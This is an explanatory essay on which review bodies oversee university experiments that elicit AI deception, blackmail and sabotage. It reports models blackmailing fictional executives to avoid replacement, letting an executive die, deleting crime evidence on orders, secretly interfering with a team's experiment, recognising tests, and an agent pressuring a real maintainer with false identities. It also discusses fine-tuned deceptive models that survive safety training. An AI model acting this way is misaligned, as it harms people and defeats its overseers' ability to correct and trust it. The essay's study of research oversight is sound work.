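# Ethics review and dual-use oversight of university experiments on AI deception

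## The experiments and the bodies that might review them

Researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often run elicitation experiments, which give an AI system a chance to deceive, blackmail or sabotage and record what it does. The system is usually a large language model working as an agent, meaning that it can read files, send messages or run code through software tools that the researchers supply. AI companies, government institutes, university laboratories and individuals with small grants all run such experiments.

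Universities have committees that review some kinds of research before it starts. These committees developed to oversee medical trials, surveys and work with dangerous pathogens. A test in which a language model threatens an invented executive does not much resemble any of these, so a researcher planning one can reasonably be unsure whom to ask. The answer depends on details of the set-up, such as whose emails the model reads and where its own emails go.

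### Anthropic's blackmail study

The best-known elicitation experiment is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2025. It followed a test of a single model, Claude Opus 4, whose design Nolan (2025) described in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. In that test, Anthropic placed the model inside a fictional company and gave it access to the internal email. The model could learn from the messages that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an extramarital affair. The design left it two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. The larger study put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers through similar simulated scenarios, with a fictional executive as the target and the opportunity for blackmail implicit in what the models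 read.

According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, software scored the results partly by searching for the right email addresses and particular threatening words. This separated models that had sent a threat from models that had only reasoned about it. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail raised an ethical problem, then did it anyway.

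A harsher scenario gave the models the chance to let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of them did so when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's plans. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived". Its researchers also acknowledged that the blackmail scenario forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real workplace would offer other options. The 96% rate therefore applies to one engineered situation and does not estimate how often Claude Opus 4 blackmailed anybody in ordinary use.

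These figures are also for 2025 models and no longer hold for some developers. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. *From 8B to Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of the original scenarios on 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs per condition. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 blackmailed in 0% or 1% of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. Other recent models had not improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%.

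A score of zero on a famous test is hard to interpret, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the scenario as a test and named the manipulation in it, which may partly explain its good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) also disclosed in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic had trained two production models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios structured like the evaluation. They warned that such training lowers the measured rate without improving behaviour much elsewhere, which makes the remaining problems harder to detect. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reported no harmful action in 48 attempts in a small replication on four newer models, and concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

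For Anthropic's own follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new simulations and searched them for failures. In one, an agent at a fictional AI project objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never resorted to blackmail in the old blackmail test, intervened without permission in 11 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. The researchers caution that they had tuned the scenario against particular models, so the rates should not be used to rank developers.

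If models behave well in scenarios they recognise as tests, researchers have a reason to build more convincing ones. This matters for ethics review because the easiest way to add realism is to use real correspondence, real people or a live internet connection.

### A university study

University researchers can run this kind of experiment with very little equipment. For *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026), at McGill University, used a written scenario and paid access to companies' models. The scenario borrows from an Anthropic scenario whose code is public. An AI agent monitors staff messages at SPEBank, an invented cryptocurrency firm, with orders to protect the firm's profits and obey its chief executive. It can send and delete messages. The agent sees an employee report evidence of fraud and accept the chief executive's invitation to the basement. The employee then writes to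 an absent colleague that he is stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive then sends a message saying that the employee has been taken care of "permanently" and that everything he wrote that day should be deleted.

Rivasseau ran 16 models ten times each and classified the 160 responses by hand. Twelve models deleted the evidence in at least half of their runs, and seven did so every time. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large stated explicitly in all ten runs that they were covering up a crime. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the injured man in all ten, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 never complied. The models in this experiment concealed a crime on orders, whereas in Anthropic's blackmail test the model acted on its own initiative. Both tests are hard to interpret for the same reason, which is that a model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. When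 Rivasseau added a line asking the four models that behaved well whether they were in a test, Claude Sonnet 4 always answered that it was, and Rivasseau could not tell whether that explained its conduct.

Rivasseau states in the paper that the experiments were simulations and that "No crime actually occurred", adding that the characters' names are random and any resemblance to real people is unintentional. In an impact statement, Rivasseau argues that the findings will prompt developers to fix the problem. The main text does not mention an ethics committee, so we cannot tell from it whether Rivasseau consulted one or needed to.

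*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger university projects, led from the University of Toronto and published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The researchers built 35 scenarios across seven industries and collected 25 responses to each from ten models. They hid the threat and the opportunity in tools and documents so that the model would discover both during simulated office work and be less likely to suspect a test. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly misbehaved at all.

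### Four possible reviewers

In the US, an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research involving human subjects before it begins. Its remit comes mainly from the Common Rule, a federal regulation that defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains certain kinds of data. In the UK and many other countries, a research ethics committee does the equivalent job, often under the university's own rules.

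A dual-use committee instead considers whether someone could use the results of legitimate research to do harm. US federal policy calls this body an institutional review entity. It usually reviews biological research, especially work on pathogens and toxins.

Conference ethics reviewers examine submitted papers, usually after a peer reviewer has flagged a concern. By then the experiment is over, so they can affect what the conference publishes but not what the researchers did.

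Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, review proposed work internally, using their own staff and policies. The reviewer of a blackmail test may be a close colleague of the people running it, but may also know the model better than any outsider could.

### Authority, expertise and ethics

People debating who should review these experiments tend to conflate three questions: whether a body has authority over the project, whether its members have the expertise to judge it, and whether the work is ethical.

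A body has authority over an experiment when a law, funding condition, university policy or contract allows it to demand a submission, require changes or stop the work. Reading the rule may show that the body has no authority, even over an experiment that sounds alarming. A board that finds a project outside its remit has not approved the project, although a researcher may be tempted to present the board's letter as approval.

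A review body's expertise depends on its members. Much of the risk in an elicitation experiment lies in technical details, such as whether the agent can reach the open internet, whether its email tool really delivers messages, and what a stranger could do with the trained model. A committee may have full power to stop a project but no member who can check the researcher's answers on any of these points. Engineers at a frontier lab probably could, but they have no say over what a university permits.

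Ethical questions can remain after both of those are answered. For example, Rivasseau printed the SPEBank prompt in full. Publication lets other scientists repeat the work, but it may also help developers train their models on that one scenario, with the misleading effect that Kutasov and colleagues describe. It also shows anyone curious which models will destroy evidence on request. Reasonable people can weigh those effects differently even when they know which committee had jurisdiction. A study can be a bad idea even if it passes every required review, and plenty of unreviewed work is harmless.

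In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) wrote that, to their knowledge, no established framework governs how researchers should conduct deception research. They proposed a four-level risk scale, the Deception Research Levels, to supply one. Their criticism is about the lack of rules made specifically for deception, so a general-purpose committee might still have authority over a particular project, depending on what the researchers plan to do.

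### One blackmail test in five variants

Suppose a group at a US university wants to know whether current models will resort to blackmail. It writes a scenario modeled on Anthropic's, in which an agent has a mailbox, faces a planned shutdown, and holds a compromising secret about the person who ordered the shutdown. The group runs the scenario 100 times on each of several models, has another model score the transcripts, and submits a paper to a conference. Five versions of this project differ in whom they affect and what they produce, and a real project might combine several.

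In Variant A, the group invents the company, its staff and every email. The agent's "send" command writes to a log file, so no message leaves the test environment, and only the researchers and, later, their readers see the threats. Rivasseau's study and Anthropic's use this design.

Variant B adds paid participants, adults whom the group recruits online. Some read transcripts and judge whether the agent is hiding something. Others play the executive and talk with the agent directly. The researchers tell them only afterwards that the agent may lie to them or threaten them. In this variant a real person receives the threat, although the company and the secret are still invented.

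In variant C the agent reads real people's emails, which might come from a published corporate archive or a mailbox that a colleague donates. Either source will contain messages from people who have never heard of the study, and some may mention a real affair or illness. The agent can find such a secret and draft a threat against the person it concerns. As in variant A, the draft goes only to the log file.

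Variant D is a live-agent experiment, in which the AI can reach real people, accounts or systems outside the test environment. Here the "send" command works. The agent can write to any address it finds or guesses, and the recipient cannot tell that the message is part of a study. Zhang (2026), in *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, described similar events in cybersecurity trials at the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff had deliberately opened internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions clearly beyond the scope of the test. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and created several false identities to press a real maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found that the unauthorised actions had caused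 no real-world harm.

In Variant E, the group changes the model itself, whereas in the other four variants it uses models as their developers supply them. It starts from an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters (weights) anyone can download, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on examples of blackmail and concealment. It then releases the new weights so that other laboratories can test methods of detecting deception. The group cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it, and later users may not be able to train the behaviour away. Starace and colleagues point to an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which deliberately implanted deceptive behaviour survived every standard safety technique the researchers tried, and one of those techniques made the model better at hiding the behaviour.

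## When an institutional review board has authority

A US board has authority over an elicitation experiment only if the experiment involves a human subject. A blackmail test set in an invented company usually doesn't involve one, even if the transcripts are alarming. A board clearly has authority over Variant B, where paid participants talk with the agent, and probably over Variant C if the emails come from a private mailbox. It has no authority over Variant A. It has authority over Variant E, the release of a model trained to blackmail, only if the training data come from real people.

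The Common Rule's definitions and exemptions, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), help determine when an institutional review board (IRB) has authority over a study. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research* (Pratt, 2025) describes how the IRB office at the University of California, San Diego, applies them to AI projects. Staff first ask whether the project is research, then whether it involves human subjects, then whether it is exempt. If it is not exempt, they decide whether an experienced reviewer can handle it or the full board must meet. The funding source also matters, because the federal rule does not cover every study at a university.

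### Research

Section 46.102(l) defines research as "a systematic investigation", including testing and evaluation, that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Every variant of the blackmail test meets this definition because the group tests its models systematically and wants to tell readers how such models behave.

Pratt illustrated the boundary of research with a chatbot for learning French. Building one that works only for its designer is probably systematic but not generalisable, whereas building one that works for anybody is both. By the same reasoning, an office manager is probably not doing research if they run a blackmail scenario once to decide whether to give an AI agent access to the office mailbox.

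Some people have argued that collecting data only to train or check an algorithm is not research either. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US health secretary, accepted this argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), but only where the developers will never apply the algorithm beyond the original dataset. A group that publishes how often commercial models attempt blackmail could not rely on that exception.

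### Human subjects

Under section 46.102(e), a human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator either obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person and then uses it, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it, or gave it for a particular purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay unpublished. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is.

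Variant A has no human subject as the Common Rule defines the term, because the executive is fictional and the language model that produces the data is not a living individual. A board therefore has no power under the rule to demand changes or stop the work. The same would be true if a US group repeated Rivasseau's SPEBank study, in which the firm and the victim are invented.

The board's authority is less certain if the group derives its "invented" emails from real ones. In *AI FAQ*, Eto and Lifson (2024) said that review of AI tests on made-up data resembling clinical records might depend on separate rules for medical devices, which a blackmail test would not normally trigger. They also pointed out that synthetic data reproduces statistical properties of real people's data, so it is not entirely fake. A group that has a model rewrite a real company's mailbox with the names changed should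 check whether readers could still recognise anyone.

Variant B clearly has human subjects. Some participants play the executive and exchange messages with software rather than an investigator, but the definition of intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, which a threatening agent does. It is harder to say whether the participants who read transcripts are human subjects. If the group wants to measure how well people notice concealment, the data are about the readers. If it pays them only to label the agent's behaviour, in place of a scoring model, the data are arguably about the agent. Pratt raised the same doubt about a survey of farm workers on antibiotic use, because the survey involves interaction with the workers but may be about the farm.

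In Variant C the group never contacts the people who wrote the emails, so they are human subjects only if the study uses or generates identifiable private information about them. A donated mailbox contains a lot of this information. The donor can consent to the study, but not on behalf of everyone who wrote to that address. The agent may also generate new private information, for example by inferring an affair from several messages that each look innocent. Correspondents who have died are not human subjects, which matters for older archives.

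The group might object that it is studying the model and only using the emails as test material. That objection relies on the words "about whom". SACHRP considered a similar objection in the case of researchers who characterise human faces using photographs scraped from websites, where the question was whether the photographs are about the people in them. The committee concluded that the drafters had not meant boards to ask this separately about identifiable private information, and that doing so would complicate decisions on exemptions unnecessarily. In an earlier version of the advice, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published in July 2022, the committee said that people whose identifiable private information researchers use should count as human subjects.

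On that reading, the correspondents in a donated mailbox are human subjects even though nobody is interested in them. A board could still decide otherwise, because the recommendations in SACHRP (2022) are advisory and do not represent the official views of HHS or its Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). IRB offices also continue to apply the phrase "about whom". Pratt's slides include it as a step in the analysis, and NC State University's *Determining if IRB Approval is Required* puts it in quotation marks in its own definition.

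Variant E has no human subjects if the group writes the training examples itself. If it trains on real correspondence, the analysis for Variant C applies, with the added problem that a model can memorise its training data. *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026), a presentation by a reviewer at Emory University, recommended expert review when researchers plan to distribute a model that could disclose participants' information. A board with authority over Variant E could therefore ask whether the weights might reveal somebody's emails, but the definition of a human subject gives it no authority to consider whether they might help a blackmailer.

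### Federal funding and university policy

The Common Rule applies to human-subjects research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. If a private foundation pays for Variant B and no agency regulates the work, the rule does not automatically apply, even though the participants and the threats they face are the same.

A university can close this gap through its own policy. According to *Is it Research?*, from Marymount University in Virginia, the university's board oversees all research with human participants by faculty, staff and students. A Marymount group would therefore have to submit Variant B regardless of who funded it. In that case the board's authority comes from the university, which can change the policy.

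Federal funding alone does not bring Variant A under the rule, because there is still no human subject. But section 46.101(d) lets an agency head apply some or all of the rule to research the agency supports, even if the rule would not otherwise cover it. An agency that funds work on AI deception could therefore make board review a condition of the grant.

### Exemptions

Human-subjects research is exempt from most of the rule if it fits one of eight categories in section 46.104. The third category, for benign behavioural interventions, is the most relevant to Variant B. It covers studies in which adults agree to take part and researchers collect their written, spoken or recorded responses. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to cause lasting harm, and the researchers must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's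 examples include an online game.

The researchers must also meet one of three conditions on the data. They can record responses so that nobody can readily identify the participants, they can show that disclosure would not damage participants' legal position, finances, education, job prospects or reputation, or they can have the IRB conduct a limited review of the privacy arrangements.

If the researchers deceive participants about the nature or purposes of the study, the exemption also requires each participant to agree in advance to take part, knowing that they will be unaware of the study's nature or purposes or misled about them. As described, Variant B fails this condition because participants learn only afterwards that the agent may lie to them or threaten them. The group could fix this without revealing what the experiment tests by telling recruits that it is withholding or misstating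 something about the study's purpose, and enrolling only those who accept this.

The threat itself might still rule out the exemption. A role-play message that threatens to expose a fictional executive's affair may be mild enough to count as benign. A threat that an agent improvises from something the participant has mentioned about their own life is harder to call benign, and researchers cannot fully control what a model will write.

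The rule restricts deception by researchers, which is not quite the same as deception by the AI. In a study that Pratt classed as exempt, adults interact with an AI and a researcher and try to guess which is human. Those participants know that one of the two is an AI. If recruits in Variant B knew from the start that the agent might lie or make threats, its lies would arguably not deceive them about the nature of the research. Telling them would make the experiment less realistic, because people who expect lies look for them.

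A study that does not qualify for an exemption can still proceed if the board reviews and approves it. If the risk is minimal and the study fits a category on a federal list, the chair or another experienced member can approve it through an expedited procedure, though only the full board can reject it. The board can also approve a consent process that leaves out or alters some of the usual information, if it documents that the study meets the regulation's conditions.

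The relevant category for Variant C is the fourth, which covers secondary use of information collected for another purpose. Identifiable private information qualifies if it is publicly available, so research that uses a published corporate email archive will probably be exempt. If it is exempt, no board has to consider what happens when an agent searches the emails for affairs and illnesses and drafts threats against the people involved.

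A donated mailbox is not publicly available, but the group could still claim the exemption if it recorded the information so that nobody could readily identify the correspondents, did not contact them and did not try to re-identify them. Saving transcripts in which the agent threatens a named person would break the first condition. Replacing the names might satisfy it, but emails often identify their writers by job, family or travel plans.

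Even without an exemption, the review might be light. SACHRP expected most AI research on existing personal data to count as minimal risk and qualify for expedited review. It also expected such research to receive a waiver of consent, because the researchers could not practicably ask everyone. The committee was thinking mainly of large datasets used to develop algorithms, and a board might reasonably see more risk in a log file that contains a credible threat to reveal a real person's affair.

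SACHRP described much AI research as "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants because of exemptions like these, which regulators developed before large-scale data collection and AI were common. The committee doubted that removing names still protects people when others can combine datasets. It also doubted that people always chose to share the information about them that counts as "public". For example, employees whose messages became public through a legal case against their employer did not choose to share them. The committee urged the health secretary to re-examine both assumptions.

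### Long-range effects

Once a study is covered and not exempt, section 46.109 gives the board power to approve it, require changes or reject it. Section 46.111 sets the criteria for approval. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the most relevant criterion here is that risks to subjects must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce. The board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks within its responsibility.

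Suppose the group combines Variants B and E. It trains a model to blackmail, tests it on paid participants and then publishes the weights. The board has authority because the study involves human participants. It can require a proper debriefing and secure storage of the transcripts, and it can limit what the model may say to participants. When deciding whether to approve the study, it cannot consider the possibility that a criminal will download the weights and use them for extortion.

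The criterion excludes harm from later use both by its sentence on long-range effects and by its limit to risks "to subjects", since the criminal's victims are not subjects. One could argue that the sentence on long-range effects does not cover the release of the weights because they are a product and not "knowledge", but the limit to subjects would still apply.

SACHRP objected that the rule treats risks and benefits differently. When seeking consent, researchers must describe foreseeable risks to the subject, but benefits "to the subject or to others". Under the approval criteria, a board likewise counts benefits to society in a study's favour but does not count risks to society against it. For the combined study, the board could give full weight to the possibility that the release will help other laboratories detect deceptive models, and none to the harm it might do.

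The committee thought this imbalance favors AI research because the field's most important harms fall on groups. It gave profiling and the reinforcement of existing bias as examples, and predicted that most boards would read the restriction as barring them from considering either. The committee did not discuss models that blackmail or deceive, but the imbalance is in the text of the regulation and applies to misuse as much as to bias.

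### Whether boards should consider downstream harm

The main argument for the restriction is that it prevents mission creep, the gradual spread of a board's work beyond its original purpose. Protecting participants is a fairly definite job. If boards also had to consider every effect on society, they would have to decide which findings the public is better off without, and their members' politics would influence those decisions. A reader commenting on PRIMR's *Taking seriously the downstream risks of research* recalled a professional meeting where it became clear that some IRB staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful.

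Board members could disagree in the same way about studies of AI deception. One member might reject a blackmail study because it could teach criminals something, and another because headlines about blackmailing chatbots could encourage bad legislation, though neither reason has to do with protecting participants.

The other argument is that a board may lack expertise. Under section 46.107, a board needs at least five members, including one scientist, one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution. None of them has to know anything about language models. To judge Variant E, the board would need to estimate how much the released weights add to what a blackmailer can already do with other open models, which is difficult even for specialists.

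Boards can partly solve this problem. The rule allows them to invite outside experts, who may advise but not vote. At Cornell University, according to Report on Research Compliance (2024), the chief information security officer and a liaison to the university's lawyers regularly attend board meetings. Eto and Lifson recommended appointing AI specialists as alternate members because a separate expert committee can delay approval unless it works in parallel with the board. At Emory, Huang described a system in which an AI reviewer gives focused advice on difficult studies and the IRB makes the decision. These arrangements would help a board understand technical risks but would not settle whether possible future misuse is a good reason to stop research.

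Elisa Hurley, executive director of PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, argued against the restriction in 2022. In *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, Hurley wrote that the most serious harms of AI research fall on the people on whom the technology is later used, and much less on the people whose data went into it, so a review system that ignores later use misses most of what can go wrong. Hurley's second post acknowledged that science has long tolerated the risk of misuse in the name of academic freedom, but said it is fair to ask publicly funded researchers to think about the consequences of their work. Hurley raised options that included deleting the restriction and setting up a separate ethics review like Stanford's, but did not settle on one.

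The reader who recalled the gun-control discussion still disliked the restriction and proposed a way around it. Boards must already consider the importance of the knowledge a study will produce, and the reader argued that this importance can be negative. The argument works reasonably well for bad science, because a misleading result is worth little or less than nothing, but it works badly for dangerous science that is accurate. A study that correctly shows how to train a persistent blackmailer produces important knowledge. The objection to it concerns what people may do with that knowledge, which boards may not consider under the regulation.

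The objections to having boards consider downstream harm are strong, but they don't rule out having someone else at the university do it. Section 46.112 already allows university officials to review research further and reject it after the IRB has approved it, although they cannot approve what the IRB has not. A university could use that power to consider downstream harm without any change in federal law. SACHRP also wanted institutions to take some responsibility for wider harms, but it warned that leaving the matter to each university would produce a patchwork of protections, and it thought that many of these harms called for federal action.

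Deleting the restriction would have little effect on most elicitation experiments. It would change what a board may consider in a study with human subjects, but would not bring Variant A or Variant E before a board.

### What universities tell researchers

University guidance on AI mostly assumes that a study has participants or uses their data. Teachers College, Columbia University, addresses other projects most plainly in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence with the IRB Recommendations from SACHRP*. It says a project "may not need IRB oversight" if the researcher's use of AI "does not involve a human or the human's data", and its board asks researchers to describe the details so that it can decide. Huang took a similar view in a presentation that does not represent Emory's official policy, saying that an AI issue "becomes IRB-relevant when it affects human subjects" and could change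 what the board requires or decides.

Newer forms and checklists follow the same approach. In May 2026 the University of Michigan added questions about AI to its IRB application. The university's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* lists agentic AI among the technologies that researchers should describe, but only for human research. West Virginia University's *Human Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a worksheet for board members, excludes any activity that the university has found not to be human research. None of this guidance mentions experiments that give an AI system a chance to deceive or blackmail.

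Marymount University is an exception because it now requires IRB review of any research that uses AI or machine learning, "regardless of human subject involvement" (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*). A group there would have to submit Variant A. The university adds that most such projects may qualify for exemption, but under the Common Rule only human-subjects research can be exempt. The board would also struggle to apply the federal approval criteria to a study with no human subjects.

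The scope of Marymount University's policy is not entirely clear. Its *IRB Manual Major Changes Summary* (2025) repeats the broad requirement in its entry on definitions, but describes the new section on AI more narrowly, as covering AI training and secondary use of data, neither of which Variant A involves. A researcher there would be wise to ask before assuming that a test of a commercial model falls outside the policy.

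The University of Washington has broadened its interpretation of "human subject" to include some people whose de-identified data AI researchers use, because someone could re-identify them. The change applies to studies led by its School of Medicine. It could affect a medical version of Variant C, but not a scenario with invented people.

OHRP could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a decision on an actual case. It does not appear to have ruled on an elicitation experiment, although there may be a determination letter that attracted no attention. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) summarizes a workshop the office held, but the subject was the use of AI in research involving humans. Under section 46.101(c), the heads of federal departments and agencies make the final judgement on whether the rule covers an activity. Without a federal ruling, a researcher with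 a borderline design has to rely on a determination from the local IRB office, and another university may reach a different one.

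## Experiments that reach real people

In Variant D, a stranger may open an email in which a language model threatens to reveal an affair. A US review board has authority if the stranger is a human subject, which here usually depends on whether an investigator obtains information about them through intervention or interaction. If the stranger is only a bystander, the board may have nothing to review.

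The Common Rule does not mention AI-written messages, but universities have already dealt with experiments that misled people online. The best-documented of these did not involve AI.

### Flawed patches for Linux

Volunteers and company engineers maintain the kernel, or core program, of the free operating system Linux. Anyone can email them a proposed change, called a patch. In August 2020 Kangjie Lu's research group at the University of Minnesota tested whether maintainers would notice patches that introduced security flaws. The group sent the patches under false identities, according to a report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board that Machek (2021) quoted in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*.

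Three of the patches were deliberately wrong. The researchers later said in an open letter that discussion on the mailing list had stopped all three before they entered the code (reproduced in Greg KH, 2021, *Re: An open letter to the Linux community*). The advisory board also found in its own review that no buggy code from the study had reached the main kernel, as TechRadar reported in *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

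The group did not contact the university's IRB before the experiment, and accounts differ on when it did. According to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, the researchers were advised during peer review to contact the board. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) reports that Lu approached the board after the controversy became public. On either account, the maintainers had already received the patches, so the board could not have prevented the experiment. It decided that the project was not human-subjects research, which meant that it had no power under the federal rule to order a debriefing.

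The decision is hard to reconcile with the text of the Common Rule. Interaction includes communication between investigator and subject, and the researchers were emailing maintainers to see how they would respond. The mailing list was public, but information that comes from an interaction does not have to be private. The board's conclusion probably depends on the words "about whom". The researchers described their aim as finding problems in the patching process, and a process is not a living individual. However, this process consisted largely of people reading code, and the experiment recorded what those people noticed. The researchers also knew that releasing the three bad patches would identify the maintainers who had replied, and said they were seeking those maintainers' consent first.

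A board that took the opposite view could still have considered allowing the study by waiving consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the main conditions for a waiver: the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm participants' rights and welfare, the research would be impracticable without it, and participants receive further information afterwards where appropriate. The Minnesota group had an argument that the study was impracticable without a waiver, because maintainers who knew about it would have been looking for bad patches. But a board could have asked whether the project's leaders might give permission without warning the reviewers. Michael Oakes, then Minnesota's incoming interim vice-president for research, agreed afterwards that the group should have asked Linux for permission.

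The Linux administrators banned the entire University of Minnesota from contributing. In *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), the university's computer science department said that its leaders had learned the details of the research that day and had suspended it. The department promised to investigate how the method had been approved. Maintainers reverted and re-examined 190 other patches, which the researchers said were unrelated to the study. The researchers withdrew their paper from a leading security conference, and conferences in the field later set up their own ethics committees.

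Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, told Times Higher Education that he had been "researched on" and was unhappy to learn of it only afterwards. Oakes, who had led IRBs for 20 years, nevertheless thought it was misguided to apply IRB processes to computer science experiments and wanted university departments to oversee them. A department would probably understand the code better than an IRB. But Minnesota's department found out about this study eight months after the patches went out, so departmental oversight could have helped only if researchers had been required to submit such plans in advance.

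The Linux kernel community has since published *Researcher Guidelines*, which treat sending a patch as interacting with developers, who have consented to receive "good faith contributions" but not intentionally flawed ones. Researchers may study public code and mailing lists freely, but before experimenting on developers' behavior they must fully disclose the experiment and get the developers' explicit agreement. The guidelines mention wasted time, damaged morale and risks to the software's users. They do not bind a university's board, though a board could treat them as good evidence of what maintainers expect.

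*A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024), a later kernel study, describes a tool that finds possible errors in how kernel code locks shared data. The researchers sent developers fixes for 32 of the issues and reported whether the developers accepted them. Their faculty's ethics committee granted a waiver for these interactions because the researchers would not deceive anyone. The contact was much like that in the Minnesota study, where strangers also sent patches and recorded the response. The committee treated it as an interaction with people, whereas the Minnesota board found no human subjects even though the patches in that study were dishonest.

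### AI accounts on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment using AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Sen and colleagues, the accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a therapist, and tailored their arguments to what users had shared online. The accounts posted about 1,700 comments without the knowledge or consent of anyone on the forum.

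These users fit the definition of a human subject more easily than the Linux maintainers do, because the researchers were studying whether the comments changed the users' minds, which is information about the users themselves. The Common Rule's exemption for benign behavioural interventions would not have applied, because the users had not agreed in advance to take part or to be deceived. A US board would therefore have had to review the study and decide whether to waive consent. It might reasonably have doubted that the risk was minimal, since comments written as a fictitious rape survivor could have reached a real one.

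The Common Rule did not govern this Swiss project. After the study became public in April 2025, the university told journalists that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plans a year earlier. The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not legally binding. The forum's moderators and Reddit officials condemned the study. The researchers decided not to publish the results, and the university said the committee would review such work more strictly.

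The Zurich committee recognised in advance a problem that the Minnesota board never had the chance to prevent. Unlike a US board with authority over a study, however, it could not make the researchers follow its advice. If Variant D had gone to a committee with only advisory powers, the group could have ignored sensible advice about warning recipients and switched on the email tool.

Debriefing would have been difficult in any case. Sen and colleagues note that it has practical limits in large or anonymous online studies. A researcher can message the accounts that replied to an AI comment, but has no list of the people who read it without replying. The problem is smaller in Variant D, where the log lists the addresses the agent wrote to, but the recipients may have forwarded the threat to a spouse, an employer or the police.

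### When the agent chooses whom to contact

The Minnesota and Zurich researchers decided in advance what kind of message people would receive, but researchers who run a live agent may not know whether it will contact anybody. In the UK AI Security Institute's trials, an agent pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer was in much the same position as the Linux developers in 2020, except that nobody at the institute had planned the contact.

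If a US university had run that trial, its board would have had to decide whether the agent's messages count as the researchers' own before it could decide whether the maintainer was a human subject. Under the Common Rule, interaction "includes" communication between investigator and subject, and an agent is not an investigator. A board could reasonably treat the agent as the investigator's instrument, as it would an automated questionnaire. The computer-security literature supports that approach. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) defines deception in research to include false statements by a system that a researcher controls. This definition fits an agent whose scenario leads it towards blackmail, but it fits less well if the agent breaks its instructions, because the researchers then no longer control it in the ordinary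 sense.

A board could also rely on intervention, as it could for the participants in Variant B. A threatening email clearly changes the recipient's environment for research purposes if the researchers gave the agent a list of targets, but this is doubtful if they only left the agent connected to the internet.

Even if the board accepts that there was an interaction, it still has to ask what information the researchers obtained and used. The answer could differ between three versions of Variant D:

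- The group records whether recipients reply, pay or call the police. The recipients are human subjects, because the study measures their behaviour.
- The group counts only the threats that the agent sends and discards any replies. The data are then arguably about the model, and the recipients are bystanders.
- The agent guesses an address that does not exist, or a filter deletes its message before anyone reads it. Nobody received the threat, so the intended recipient is neither a subject nor, in practice, a bystander.

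A recipient's status might also change after the experiment. If the researchers planned to discard replies but later decide to analyse how a maintainer detected the agent's false identities, they would be using information about a living individual. A determination based on the original plan would no longer fit the project, so the group should return to the board before doing the analysis.

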